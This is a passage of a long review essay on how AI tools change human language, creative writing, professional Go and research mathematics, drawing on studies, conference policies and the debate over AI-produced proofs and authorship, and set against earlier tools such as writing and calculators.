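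The estimate assumes that, without LLMs, word use would have followed its trend from 2018 to 2022. If authors have since picked up the marker words and now use them unaided, the estimate is too high. Surveys suggest that the estimate is about right. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70 per cent of researchers said they used LLMs for help with writing, and the word-based estimate for that year is 77 per cent.

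News writing has changed less than scientific writing. Juzek listed the twenty words that the model overused most in each of 34 languages, then compared how often they appeared in news text from 2020–2021 and from 2023–2024. The words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average rise of 15 per cent. Words that the model and the journalists had used at the same rate became 4.5 per cent less common. The model overused similar words across languages, including verbs meaning "emphasise" in 24 of the 34.

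### From writing into speech

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing that people have adopted words such as "delve" themselves, because an author can leave an AI tool's wording in a paper without having chosen it. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compares 22 million words of conversation from science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Of 20 words that LLMs overuse, 14 became more common and six became less common, but only five of the increases were statistically significant. Synonyms of these words showed no significant overall change. With only two periods to compare, Anderson and colleagues could not tell whether the rise began with ChatGPT, and they leave its cause open.

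In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tracked words month by month and found the same vocabulary spreading in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Many speakers read such talks from a script, so the researchers turned to podcasts, and they have since extended the study to April 2026. It now covers 824,634 episodes that their software, trained on human judgments, classified as sounding like spontaneous conversation.

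Words go in and out of fashion anyway, so the researchers built a comparison for each word, called a synthetic control. For "delve", they combined words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, in proportions that reproduced the ups and downs of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. The use of this mixture after the release gives a rough estimate of how often "delve" would have been used without ChatGPT. Thirteen to eighteen months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was 44 per cent higher than this estimate, with a plausible range of 22 to 63 per cent.

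A word might stray from its mixture by chance, or because it was already catching on. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure with words that ChatGPT does not favour, hardly any strayed as far as "delve". They also ran the test as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, and on average the use of its favoured words did not speed up after those dates. The rise was strongest among the words ChatGPT favours most, and 28 of the top 36 became more common. To explain these results, an ordinary fashion would have had to start at about the same time as ChatGPT and happen to involve the same words.

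The rise did not occur in sports podcasts, and in other podcasts it lasted for only some words. "Delve" peaked in mid-2024, when people came to see it as a sign of AI writing, and speakers now use it less than the mixture predicts. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more common.

Podcasts can't show how a speaker picked up a word, so Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other synonym 23 per cent. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. People copy words from human partners to a similar degree, but a few chatbots talk with hundreds of millions of people. The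 experiment took a single session, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts.

The podcast hosts' increased use of "delve" is a small change in practice. They already knew the word, and nothing suggests that they gained or lost a mental skill. The words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech, so the change is not evidence of lost variety.

### Better stories that resemble one another

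The worry about homogenisation owes much to *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), for which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. About a third wrote unaided, a third could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers could use AI.

Writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1 per cent higher than unaided writers for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for "usefulness", roughly the chance that the story could grow into a publishable book. The gains went to people who had done poorly on an earlier test of creativity. AI made no difference to the ratings of the most creative writers, who did well in every group.

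Doshi and Hauser then used software to score how similar the stories were in meaning. Stories by people with access to AI were more alike, by about a tenth of the range of scores among unaided writers. These writers had stayed fairly close to the ideas GPT-4 gave them. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

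Many later experiments had similar results. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled 28 studies in *Generative AI and Creativity* and found that people working with AI produced less diverse ideas (effect size −0.86). In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less varied than ideas from people in all 32 comparisons.

The models are part of the cause. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) found that stories by ten LLMs resembled one another more than stories by people did. Telling the models what to avoid, or increasing the randomness of their output, made little difference. More elaborate prompts may help. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), prompts that included individual biographies cut the average similarity of AI-written fiction from 0.682 to 0.580,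 but few people would write such a prompt for an email.

### When variety survives or grows

Doshi and Hauser's writers could only get ideas from the AI. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) let people use it as they liked. They asked 200 people to write a short story and 400 to write a sales pitch for a digital camera, half of them with AI. The AI's first drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". People edited the drafts and asked for changes, and their final texts were much more varied, but still significantly more alike than unaided writers' texts on 19 of 28 tests.

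Jo and Raghavan also offered some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. In the camera experiment, AI users who were competing to be original wrote more varied pitches, though still less varied than those of people working alone. Participants with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its wording, so familiarity with the tool may not prevent the loss of variety.

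The variety of stories written with AI also depends on which part of the work people keep. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories along chains of contributors who planned, wrote, reviewed and revised them. Readers rated stories from all-AI chains as more creative than those from all-human chains, but the AI stories were less varied. Putting one person in charge of the plan, the stage that calculators have always left to their users, made the stories more varied without lowering their ratings. Having a person do the revising also added variety, but it lowered the ratings.

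Some experiments have found that AI increases variety. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, showed more than 800 people a few creative uses for an object such as a tyre and asked them to add one. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, people's ideas became more diverse but no more creative. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, had networks of people, AI agents or both rewrite a story about a lost key 25 times. People on their own stayed close to the original. AI agents on their own began with varied stories that gradually became more alike, and the mixed networks ended with the most variety. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) also found that people made more unique guesses in mixed groups.

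These results may conflict less than they seem to. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers each started from their own idea, so advice from a single model gave the writers who used it something in common. In the experiments with tyres and the lost key, people without AI were already borrowing from one another, and the AI brought in material from outside. AI may therefore reduce variety among people who would otherwise work independently and increase it in groups that are already converging. None of these experiments varied both conditions, so this remains a guess.

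### Writing in a second language

Many people who write in a second language want to sound more like everyone else. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025 LLMs helped with 72 per cent of papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, and 37 per cent of papers from countries where most people are. The true difference may be smaller, because native speakers may be better at spotting and deleting words that chatbots overuse. Before 2023, these words were much rarer in papers from the first group of countries. By 2025 the two groups used them about equally often. This convergence made scientific English more uniform, but it also removed a disadvantage for non-native speakers.

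AI help can also change more than grammar. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, describe an experiment in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, argues that models flatten cultures because they favour statistically frequent expressions. A biomedical abstract probably loses little this way, since its form was already international, but an essay about a family meal could lose a lot. Yakura and colleagues write that readers may come to treat words like "delve" as a mark of low skill, which would hurt the people who rely most on AI for their English.

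### The feedback loop

Several of these researchers worry about a feedback loop. Companies train models on human text, people pick up the models' habits, and companies train new models on what those people write. With each round, these habits could grow stronger and rarer ways of writing could disappear.

After the initial training, companies adjust models towards the answers that human raters prefer, so models do not simply reproduce the average of what people write. Anderson and colleagues suspect that this adjustment is why models favour words like "delve". In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) call AI both a mirror and an engine of culture, since it reflects what people have written and also changes what they write next. This two-way influence is hard to study because text written since 2022 is not a reliable record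 of how people write unaided.

Researchers have observed people using the models' words in writing and speech, but they know much less about what happens when companies train new models on that language. Liapis and Panagopoulos describe experiments in which models trained indiscriminately on AI output lost the rarer features of the original data, an effect called model collapse. Other researchers avoided this effect by adding AI text to human text instead of replacing the human text. Yakura and colleagues object that human text is a weaker safeguard if people have already absorbed the models' habits. No study described here follows a single habit from a model to people and then into a later model.

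The loop can also correct itself. Once people recognised "delve" as a sign of AI, speakers used it less, and OpenAI's later models did too. But people can only avoid a habit they have noticed, and 97 per cent of participants in the picture game noticed nothing.

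## Two practices changed by AI: Go and research mathematics

The spread of "delve" left most of what people do with language unchanged. AI has changed professional Go and research mathematics much more, because in both a program can now do the central activity better than the best people. Go players have faced this since 2016, but mathematicians only in the past few months.

### Go after AlphaGo

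In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board. Nobody can calculate more than a small part of the possible sequences of moves, so players rely on judgement and on patterns that teachers have handed down for centuries. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

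Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. To score the quality of each move, they used a program stronger than any human to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move the player chose and after the move it rated best. The score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If the program's move would have given a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gave 49 per cent, the player's move scores 97. They scored novelty by how early in a game a move produced a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game.

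The quality of professional Go play changed little for more than six decades, then rose after programs overtook the best humans. Players also made more novel moves, and those moves became more likely to be good. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore, which improved their play. The timing fits this explanation, but the study covers a single worldwide community, so it has no control group of professionals who never saw the programs.

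People who study with AI will tend to choose moves that AI rates highly, so a score based on AI ratings could rise without anyone getting better at winning. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study that used a similar score, gives some evidence that the score is linked to winning. Across nearly a million moves in professional games, winners fell short of the program's choice by an average of 3.43 points and losers by 3.88. The difference is small for one move, but it adds up over the 75 or so moves each player makes in the part of the game that the study covers. The programs do have blind spots, and in 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat one of the strongest in 14 games out of 15 by using a weakness that another computer had found.

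### Do players understand the moves or memorise them?

Professionals can't consult a computer during a tournament game, so the improvement is a gain in unaided performance. Shin and colleagues calculated that about 40 per cent of it came from moves that players could have memorised by studying AI. The rest came from better moves that differed from the AI's choice.

The timing also suggests that players did more than copy. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* found that professionals improved only after they could see how the programs reached their decisions, not from watching AlphaGo's moves alone. From late 2017, free programs let a player try any move and see how it changed the estimated chance of winning and what the program would play next. The programs give no explanation in words of why a move is bad, but a player can often work it out by trying several alternatives.

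Another study, by Sukwoong Choi and colleagues, analysed about 750,000 professional moves from before and after the programs became available, according to the blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2022). Play improved most in the early stages of a game, and young players improved more than older ones. Opening positions recur from game to game while later ones hardly ever do, so memorising would produce this pattern. But judgement also matters most in the opening, when the outcome is least certain, so better judgement could explain it too.

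Openings certainly changed. Teachers used to discourage players from invading a corner at the 3-3 point early in the game, because it gives the opponent a strong wall facing the centre. AlphaGo did it anyway, and professionals now do it routinely. Many complain that openings have become alike because everyone studies with the same few programs. This can be consistent with the rise in novelty, because Shin and colleagues compared each game with the games before it, so a new fashion counts as novel even if every player follows it. But if players were all repeating the same long memorised lines, the first new move would come later in each game and the novelty score would fall. The score had not fallen up to 2021, which suggests that players shared opening patterns but soon began to play differently.

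### Why people still play

Lee Sedol retired in 2019, explaining that even the top human player would now face "an entity that cannot be defeated". Others kept playing, and sponsors kept funding tournaments. South Korea's leading player, Shin Jin-seo, has won more than a billion won (roughly $700,000) in prize money in a single year. Prize money at the top is weak evidence of how ordinary professionals are doing, since many of them live by teaching or commentary. Viewers can now see a program's estimate of who is winning, which once only a strong commentator could provide. But a talented child who lives far from the best academies can now study with a program stronger than any partner those academies could offer.

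Go also needed a new rule against using AI during games. In 2020 South Korea's Go association suspended a thirteen-year-old professional for a year for using AI in an online game. A ban makes sense in Go because a game is a contest between two people and has no other purpose that a machine could serve better.

### What AI now does in mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and at the start of 2026 only one had been solved. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a second, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. The AI's answer was that a flow that begins smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where a quantity such as speed grows without limit in a finite time.

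Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis limits how irregularly prime numbers can be spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and mathematicians can estimate this number with a formula instead of counting. The Riemann hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million. The actual error is only 38,263, but the guarantee also holds for numbers too large for anyone to check. The four-page announcement came with a proof of 17 million lines of computer code.

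AI also does a lot of routine research. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that language models can produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, asks models to look for references and counterexamples and to attempt proofs. When a model produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks two or three others what is wrong with it, then reads it critically. Agreement among the models does not prove the argument correct, partly because different models tend to make related mistakes.

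### Choosing problems

Mathematicians used to value a famous problem mainly for what its solution was likely to teach them. If everyone had failed to answer a question for a century, whoever answered it had probably found a new method that others could use. An AI company has a different reason to choose the same problem, since solving it is good advertising.

Companies' choices may influence mathematicians' choices. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, grew out of a 2025 workshop in Leiden. The Next Web reports that its drafters warned that researchers might pick problems because AI can solve them and not because they matter. They also told policymakers, "Don't believe the hype". Michael Harris, one of the drafters, worries in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026)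 that company publicity gives outsiders a distorted idea of what mathematicians are trying to do.

AI can widen an individual's choice of problems. Idrissi had years of notes on questions to look into "later" and has finally begun to work on them. This may be why Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, lists choosing the problem among the contributions that still deserve credit, along with making a decisive observation and creating concepts. Guo would give no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that work by hand. But the tools improve so fast that the same paper could earn much less credit a few months later.

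### Checking proofs by computer

Mathematicians used to check a proof by reading it, and a long one could take referees years. With a proof checker such as Lean, a person or an AI writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language, and a fairly small program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the argument.

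People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. This is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which takes only a few lines to state, and harder for a theorem that depends on long chains of new definitions. Reading the 17 million lines of the proof, however, would take more than six months at one line a second, day and night.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, use this gap to distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas that they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. A very complicated logical proof used to come with an intelligible one, because nobody could construct it without first having the ideas. With AI, mathematicians can now have a logical proof without the ideas. They have also had ideas without complete proofs. William Thurston's work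 on three-dimensional shapes was full of insight, but some critics complained that its incomplete proofs discouraged others from working in the area. De Toffoli and Duede think that solving a problem takes both kinds of proof, and that it is not yet clear whether OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes offers an intelligible one.

### Who is the author?

In May OpenAI published a paper on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The paper listed "OpenAI" as its only author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports how that came about. Fortnow's co-blogger had named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had made the result possible, and that it was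 wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. Fortnow agreed in this case but expected harder cases.

Most publishers refuse to list an AI as an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The Leiden Declaration takes the same position, and thousands of mathematicians have signed it. Anthropic has nevertheless listed Claude as an author, Quanta Magazine reported in November ("What does authorship mean in the age of AI?"). Some mathematicians declined to sign the declaration because they think an AI that produces a valid proof deserves authorship. *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on Harris's blog Silicon Reckoner, replies that human authorship is a political position and does not follow from an abstract concept of an author.

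The two sides are partly talking about different things, because an author's name on a paper records both who had the ideas and who will answer for mistakes. Claude can be credited with ideas but can't answer for mistakes. If a company is named instead, it can answer for them, but readers have to guess who had the ideas.

Disclosure is a less contentious way to record what AI did. According to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, the share of new mathematics papers posted online that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. About 6 per cent credited it with a substantial research contribution. Quanta reported that by late November about half of new papers disclosed some contribution from AI. Some of this rise may come from authors who already used AI and began to admit it because the Leiden Declaration and many colleagues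 urged them to. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, the mathematician Hendrik De Bie (2026) set out to write politely to individual authors about their duty to report their methods. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to make detailed disclosure compulsory.

### Refereeing at STOC

Theoretical computer science, which is essentially a branch of mathematics, has changed its rules the most. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the most prestigious. In explaining its new policies, STOC's programme committee wrote that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. Such authors cannot answer basic questions after a talk, which defeats much of the purpose of a conference.

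The committee was also worried about numbers. STOC had received about 800 papers in each of the past two years. Two other theory conferences had just seen rises of 50 and 66 per cent, and ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had gone from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year. For its 2027 meeting STOC adopted several rules as an experiment:

- No author may appear on more than five papers.
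- STOC's call for papers requires every listed author to be human and responsible for the work, and to disclose any substantial use of AI.
- Submissions carry their authors' names and are public, so reviewers can use AI on them without breaching confidentiality.
- An author must appear in a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the paper.

The video is the most radical of these. STOC's instructions allow authors to prepare their slides with AI, but a person has to give the talk. Reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. A correct and important theorem is no longer enough, and a human author must also show that they understand it. This may be unfair to good mathematicians who explain things badly. A good talk also doesn't show who had the ideas, since someone could study an AI's proof until they could present it well, though the committee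 might be content with that.

The committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 papers, or more if it did nothing. STOC's public list shows 1,665. The rules did not keep submissions near their old level, but nobody knows how many there would have been without them. FOCS, a similar conference, has begun considering more basic questions. The *FOCS community survey*, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, asks researchers which of the conference's traditional goals, such as selecting the best papers and introducing young people to the field, should remain a priority.

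### Training and hiring

Students learn to do research by working on problems that a supervisor expects to be within their reach. Those are also the problems an AI is most likely to solve in an afternoon. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example of what a student can gain from a problem they don't solve. At about eleven, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The differences between successive cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125) are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the differences between those are always 6. Finding this pattern without help later gave Gowers a much better understanding of polynomials.

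A student who asks an AI for the proof will miss this, just as the students who had chatbots do their homework missed out on practice. Established mathematicians have less to lose. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career" and says the real question is how to protect what needs protecting before it is too late. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes a warning that without adaptation there will be "no more math in 50 years".

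Hiring committees can no longer take a long list of papers as evidence that a candidate can do research. In November Fortnow reported, in "How Will We Judge?", that a group of theory faculty had asked committees to consider any works a candidate produced before July 2026 but at most three from then on, and to test how well candidates understand them. Etingof and Gerovitch likewise recommend talks, discussion and oral examinations. They expect mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" in which a career depends on having proved things first. Testing understanding takes more time than counting papers, and a department with hundreds of applicants may still count papers to decide whom to interview.

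### Is a solved problem a loss?

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems but object to companies using those problems as a benchmark. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. After a great proof, mathematicians used to spend years giving talks, simplifying the argument and connecting it to other work, until students could learn it from a textbook. Companies often rush to announce results without a proper account of the methods or of earlier research. The medallists fear that if AI produces answers faster than people can absorb them, mathematicians will stop handing ideas on to one another.

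More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. Proofs and Prompts published two replies together as *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding is the true value of mathematics but thinks that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb, and they often use theorems they have not studied closely. Nguyen thinks they can treat AI's verified proofs the same way and should look for new questions.

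The other reply, by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, shares the medallists' values and blames mathematicians for not acting on them. Universities have long judged people by the number of papers they publish, so it is odd to blame machines for being good at producing results. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, also doubts that mathematicians ever put ideas and students first. These criticisms are fair, but they don't refute the declaration, because if proofs were already a poor measure of understanding when people wrote them, they are a worse one now that machines can write them.

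Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agrees that mathematics is in crisis but doubts that all mathematicians want the same thing. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others try to understand in order to solve problems. Gowers is nearer the second group and did not want to tell its members that their attitude was wrong. They have perhaps lost the most, since AI has taken over the problem-solving they valued for its own sake. The philosophical claim that understanding was always the point won't console them.

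The two sides also disagree about how much an answer is worth without an explanation. Timothy Nguyen calls understanding partly a luxury. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, replies in effect that nobody can work out what they need to know without it. Each is right about some problems. Mathematicians have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and a bare yes would establish all their conclusions at once. A bare yes to whether Navier–Stokes solutions can break down would help far less, because physicists would want to know which flows break down and whether anything like them could occur in a real fluid.

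Some mathematicians would rather change what earns credit than slow AI down. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes rewarding "motivated explanations", which show why a result is true and how someone might have thought of it, as mathematicians have rewarded new proofs. This would bring incentives closer to the values the medallists describe. But AI might come to outdo people at explanation, and Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI's progress will stop at proving theorems. András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), avoids this difficulty by valuing people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, whoever makes the discoveries. Even a perfect explanation by a machine does not give people that ability until they have worked through it.

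### Can mathematicians just keep playing?

Go players kept playing after 2016, and some people advise mathematicians to carry on too. De Toffoli and Duede think this advice is partly right. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes the aim of a game, which is to win, from the purpose of playing it, which may be the struggle itself. Gowers's childhood calculations had this kind of purpose, and they were no less worthwhile because Euler had settled the case of cubes two centuries earlier. Much of mathematical education works the same way. Students learn by proving theorems already in their textbooks, and they will keep learning from this however many new theorems AI proves.

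De Toffoli and Duede still call the advice an unnecessary retreat, because mathematics is not a game. However strong Go programs become, two people can still play a game that nobody has played before. But once someone has proved the Riemann hypothesis, nobody else can be the first to prove it. Go players can also ban AI from their games. A mathematician can choose to work without AI, as the Fields medallist Peter Scholze does, but cannot stop others from using it, and a theorem is just as true if someone using AI proves it first.

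Go gives more reason to hope that people can gain understanding from AI. Players learned little from AlphaGo's moves alone but a great deal from programs they could question. For now, 17 million lines of Lean seem more like AlphaGo's moves alone. If AI systems also become good at answering questions about their proofs, mathematicians may learn from them as Go players did. One difference is that Go players can soon use what they learn in games against other people.

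The two practices also have different funders. Sponsors pay for Go tournaments because audiences like to watch people compete, and nobody outside Go needs the result. Governments and universities pay mathematicians to teach and to make discoveries that physicists, engineers and cryptographers use. A funder who mainly wanted the discoveries could now buy many of them from an AI company.

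## How the earlier cases are used to predict AI's effects

Forecasts about AI often depend on which earlier tool the forecaster has in mind. The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Tool | What people handed over | What stayed with them | Measured effect on unaided skill | How institutions responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Keeping records, carrying messages | Composing and interpreting | No good evidence of worse memory; specific gains, such as hearing separate sounds | Schools, written laws, official records |
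| Printing | Copying texts | Writing, reading and judging them | Not measured directly | Schools, censorship |
| Abacus | Holding the running total | The arithmetic | Better arithmetic, no general gain | Extra lessons in several Asian countries |
| Pocket calculator | Carrying out the sum | Choosing the sum, interpreting the answer | Little short-term loss where schools also taught written methods | Exam papers with and without calculators |
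| Satellite navigation | Working out the route | Choosing where to go | Less knowledge of the route; lasting loss of skill unproven | London kept its taxi examination |
| Web search | Storing facts | Asking, and judging sources | No lasting loss shown | Few formal rules |
| AI assistants | Anything from one step to a whole essay or proof | Whatever the user keeps or a teacher requires | Often a loss where AI did the work, little or none where it gave hints | Bans, oral checks, disclosure rules |

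Universities are still working out how to respond to AI. In November 2026 the philosophy department at Trinity College in Connecticut banned students from using AI for any purpose in its courses, even to summarise the reading, as Weinberg (2026) reports in *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use*. In *The essay isn't dead*, the philosopher Lisa Herzog (2026) describes keeping the essay and planning a short oral check with every student. None of the 22 essays seemed to be written by AI, so Herzog used the meetings to discuss the students' ideas and writing. In earlier years, when such conversations were optional, hardly anyone came. But the class was small and keen, and Herzog worries that this kind of teaching will become even more of a privilege than it already is.

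### "People always worry about new tools"

The most popular lesson from this history is that worries about AI will probably prove false, because people's alarms about every earlier tool did.

Some of the earlier alarms proved right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* sorts past fears by how accurate they were. Some were quaint, such as the idea that trains were too fast for souls. Others, including the fear that writing would destroy memory, were predictably wrong because they assumed that a technology would fundamentally change human beings. But people were broadly right that digital technology would destroy industries and that cars would change towns. The wrong predictions in this list are about people's basic capacities, and most of the right ones are about how people live. The record is therefore more reassuring about mental skills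 than about practices, and much of the present worry about AI, including the Fields medallists', concerns practices.

Other fears came partly true. Socrates was right that a text cannot answer its reader's questions. Anyone who worried in 1487 that the press would spread dangerous nonsense could have pointed to the *Malleus maleficarum*. *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, a 2025 Atlantic essay by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, gives a more recent example. When colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came to rely on computer simulations, the physicist Victor Weisskopf told them that the computer understood the answer but he doubted they did. The usual list of false alarms omits such fears because, once they come true, they look like ordinary facts.

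People who conclude that an alarm about a tool was false have usually grown up with that tool. In the nineteenth century, middle-class families who wanted to hear a Brahms symphony at home often played it themselves as a piano duet. The gramophone gave their grandchildren far more music but far less reason to learn the piano. Someone raised on recordings may think the gain outweighs the loss, while someone who learned the symphony by playing it may disagree. Literate people likewise judge literacy by standards that literacy helped to create, such as careful analysis of a long argument. This does not make their verdict wrong, since Thamus's standards also came from the world he knew.

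People who have worked both with and without a new tool are the most useful sources on its effects. In the 1980s the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff studied pulp mills in the American South that were changing to computer control. Operators who had judged the pulp by touch now watched numbers on a screen. According to Appiah, the new system was faster, cleaner and safer, but it took the meaning out of the work. One operator compared it to riding a powerful horse while "someone is sitting behind you on the saddle holding the reins". Teachers, programmers and mathematicians can now compare working with and without AI, but children starting school today will not be able to, so researchers have limited time to collect these accounts.

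Even if all six earlier tools in the table had been harmless, six cases would be too few to make harm from the next one very unlikely. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, starts by treating every rate of harm from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After h harmful cases out of n, it puts the chance that the next will be harmful at (h + 1)/(n + 2). With no harmful cases out of six, that is 1/8. A different starting assumption would give a different figure.

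Predicting AI's effects from earlier tools also assumes that AI is the same kind of tool, and not everyone who uses the earlier cases to reassure people believes that. Fang and colleagues, who say that literacy amplified the intellect when it was expected to ruin it, write a person's mental output as A × C^α × K^β × E^γ. C is the person's mental capacity, K is the knowledge within reach, E is the effort they make, A is a constant, and the exponents show how much each factor matters. In their equations, writing and printing increase K, whereas AI multiplies C and E, so AI does something that writing did not. The equations also leave out the outcome people fear, which is that a person's own capacity will shrink through disuse.

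Past false alarms are a better reason to ask for evidence than to dismiss a specific mechanism. The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar proposed such a mechanism in a 2026 model of "knowledge collapse", which Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, explain and criticise. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about one patient and also adds a little to what doctors in general know. If AI supplies the diagnosis, the doctor makes less effort and adds less. Kallel and El Louadi give a simplified version:

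G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

G is the stock of shared knowledge now and G′ is the stock in the next period. δ is the share lost each period, e is people's average effort, and λ is the rate at which effort adds to the stock. The stock is steady when G = λe/δ, so if effort falls by a third and stays there, shared knowledge eventually falls by a third. Effort may then fall further, because advice about a particular case is less useful to someone who lacks the general knowledge to interpret it. Past a certain point the stock falls to a much lower level, and the AI's advice gets worse too, because it depends on the same stock.

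This happens only if people cut their effort sharply as AI gets more accurate, and the 2026 model does not estimate how sharply they do. One of Kallel and El Louadi's objections to the model is the long record of earlier alarms. That record is little evidence about this loop, because calculators did not work out which sums to do and printed medical textbooks did not diagnose patients. Kallel and El Louadi also propose measuring how much effort people withdraw in different fields, which is a much better test.

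### AI as a cultural and social technology

A more careful use of the analogy starts by saying what kind of thing AI is. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an article in Science, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models are a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to think of them mainly as intelligent agents. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the psychologist Alison Gopnik groups them with writing, print, libraries, search engines and Wikipedia.

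One of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas travel between minds (Shalizi, 2025). An idea cannot pass directly from one mind to another, so it has to go through something outside them, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. Shalizi thinks LLMs change this process, and describes them more as "a new form of information retrieval" than as minds.

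Farrell and colleagues also compare large models with markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, social institutions that condense what many people know or want into something simpler. A market price reflects the plans of thousands of buyers and sellers but leaves out nearly all the detail. Official statistics do the same for a population, and a model does it for an enormous body of text. These summaries are useful because they are short, but somebody has to decide what to leave out.

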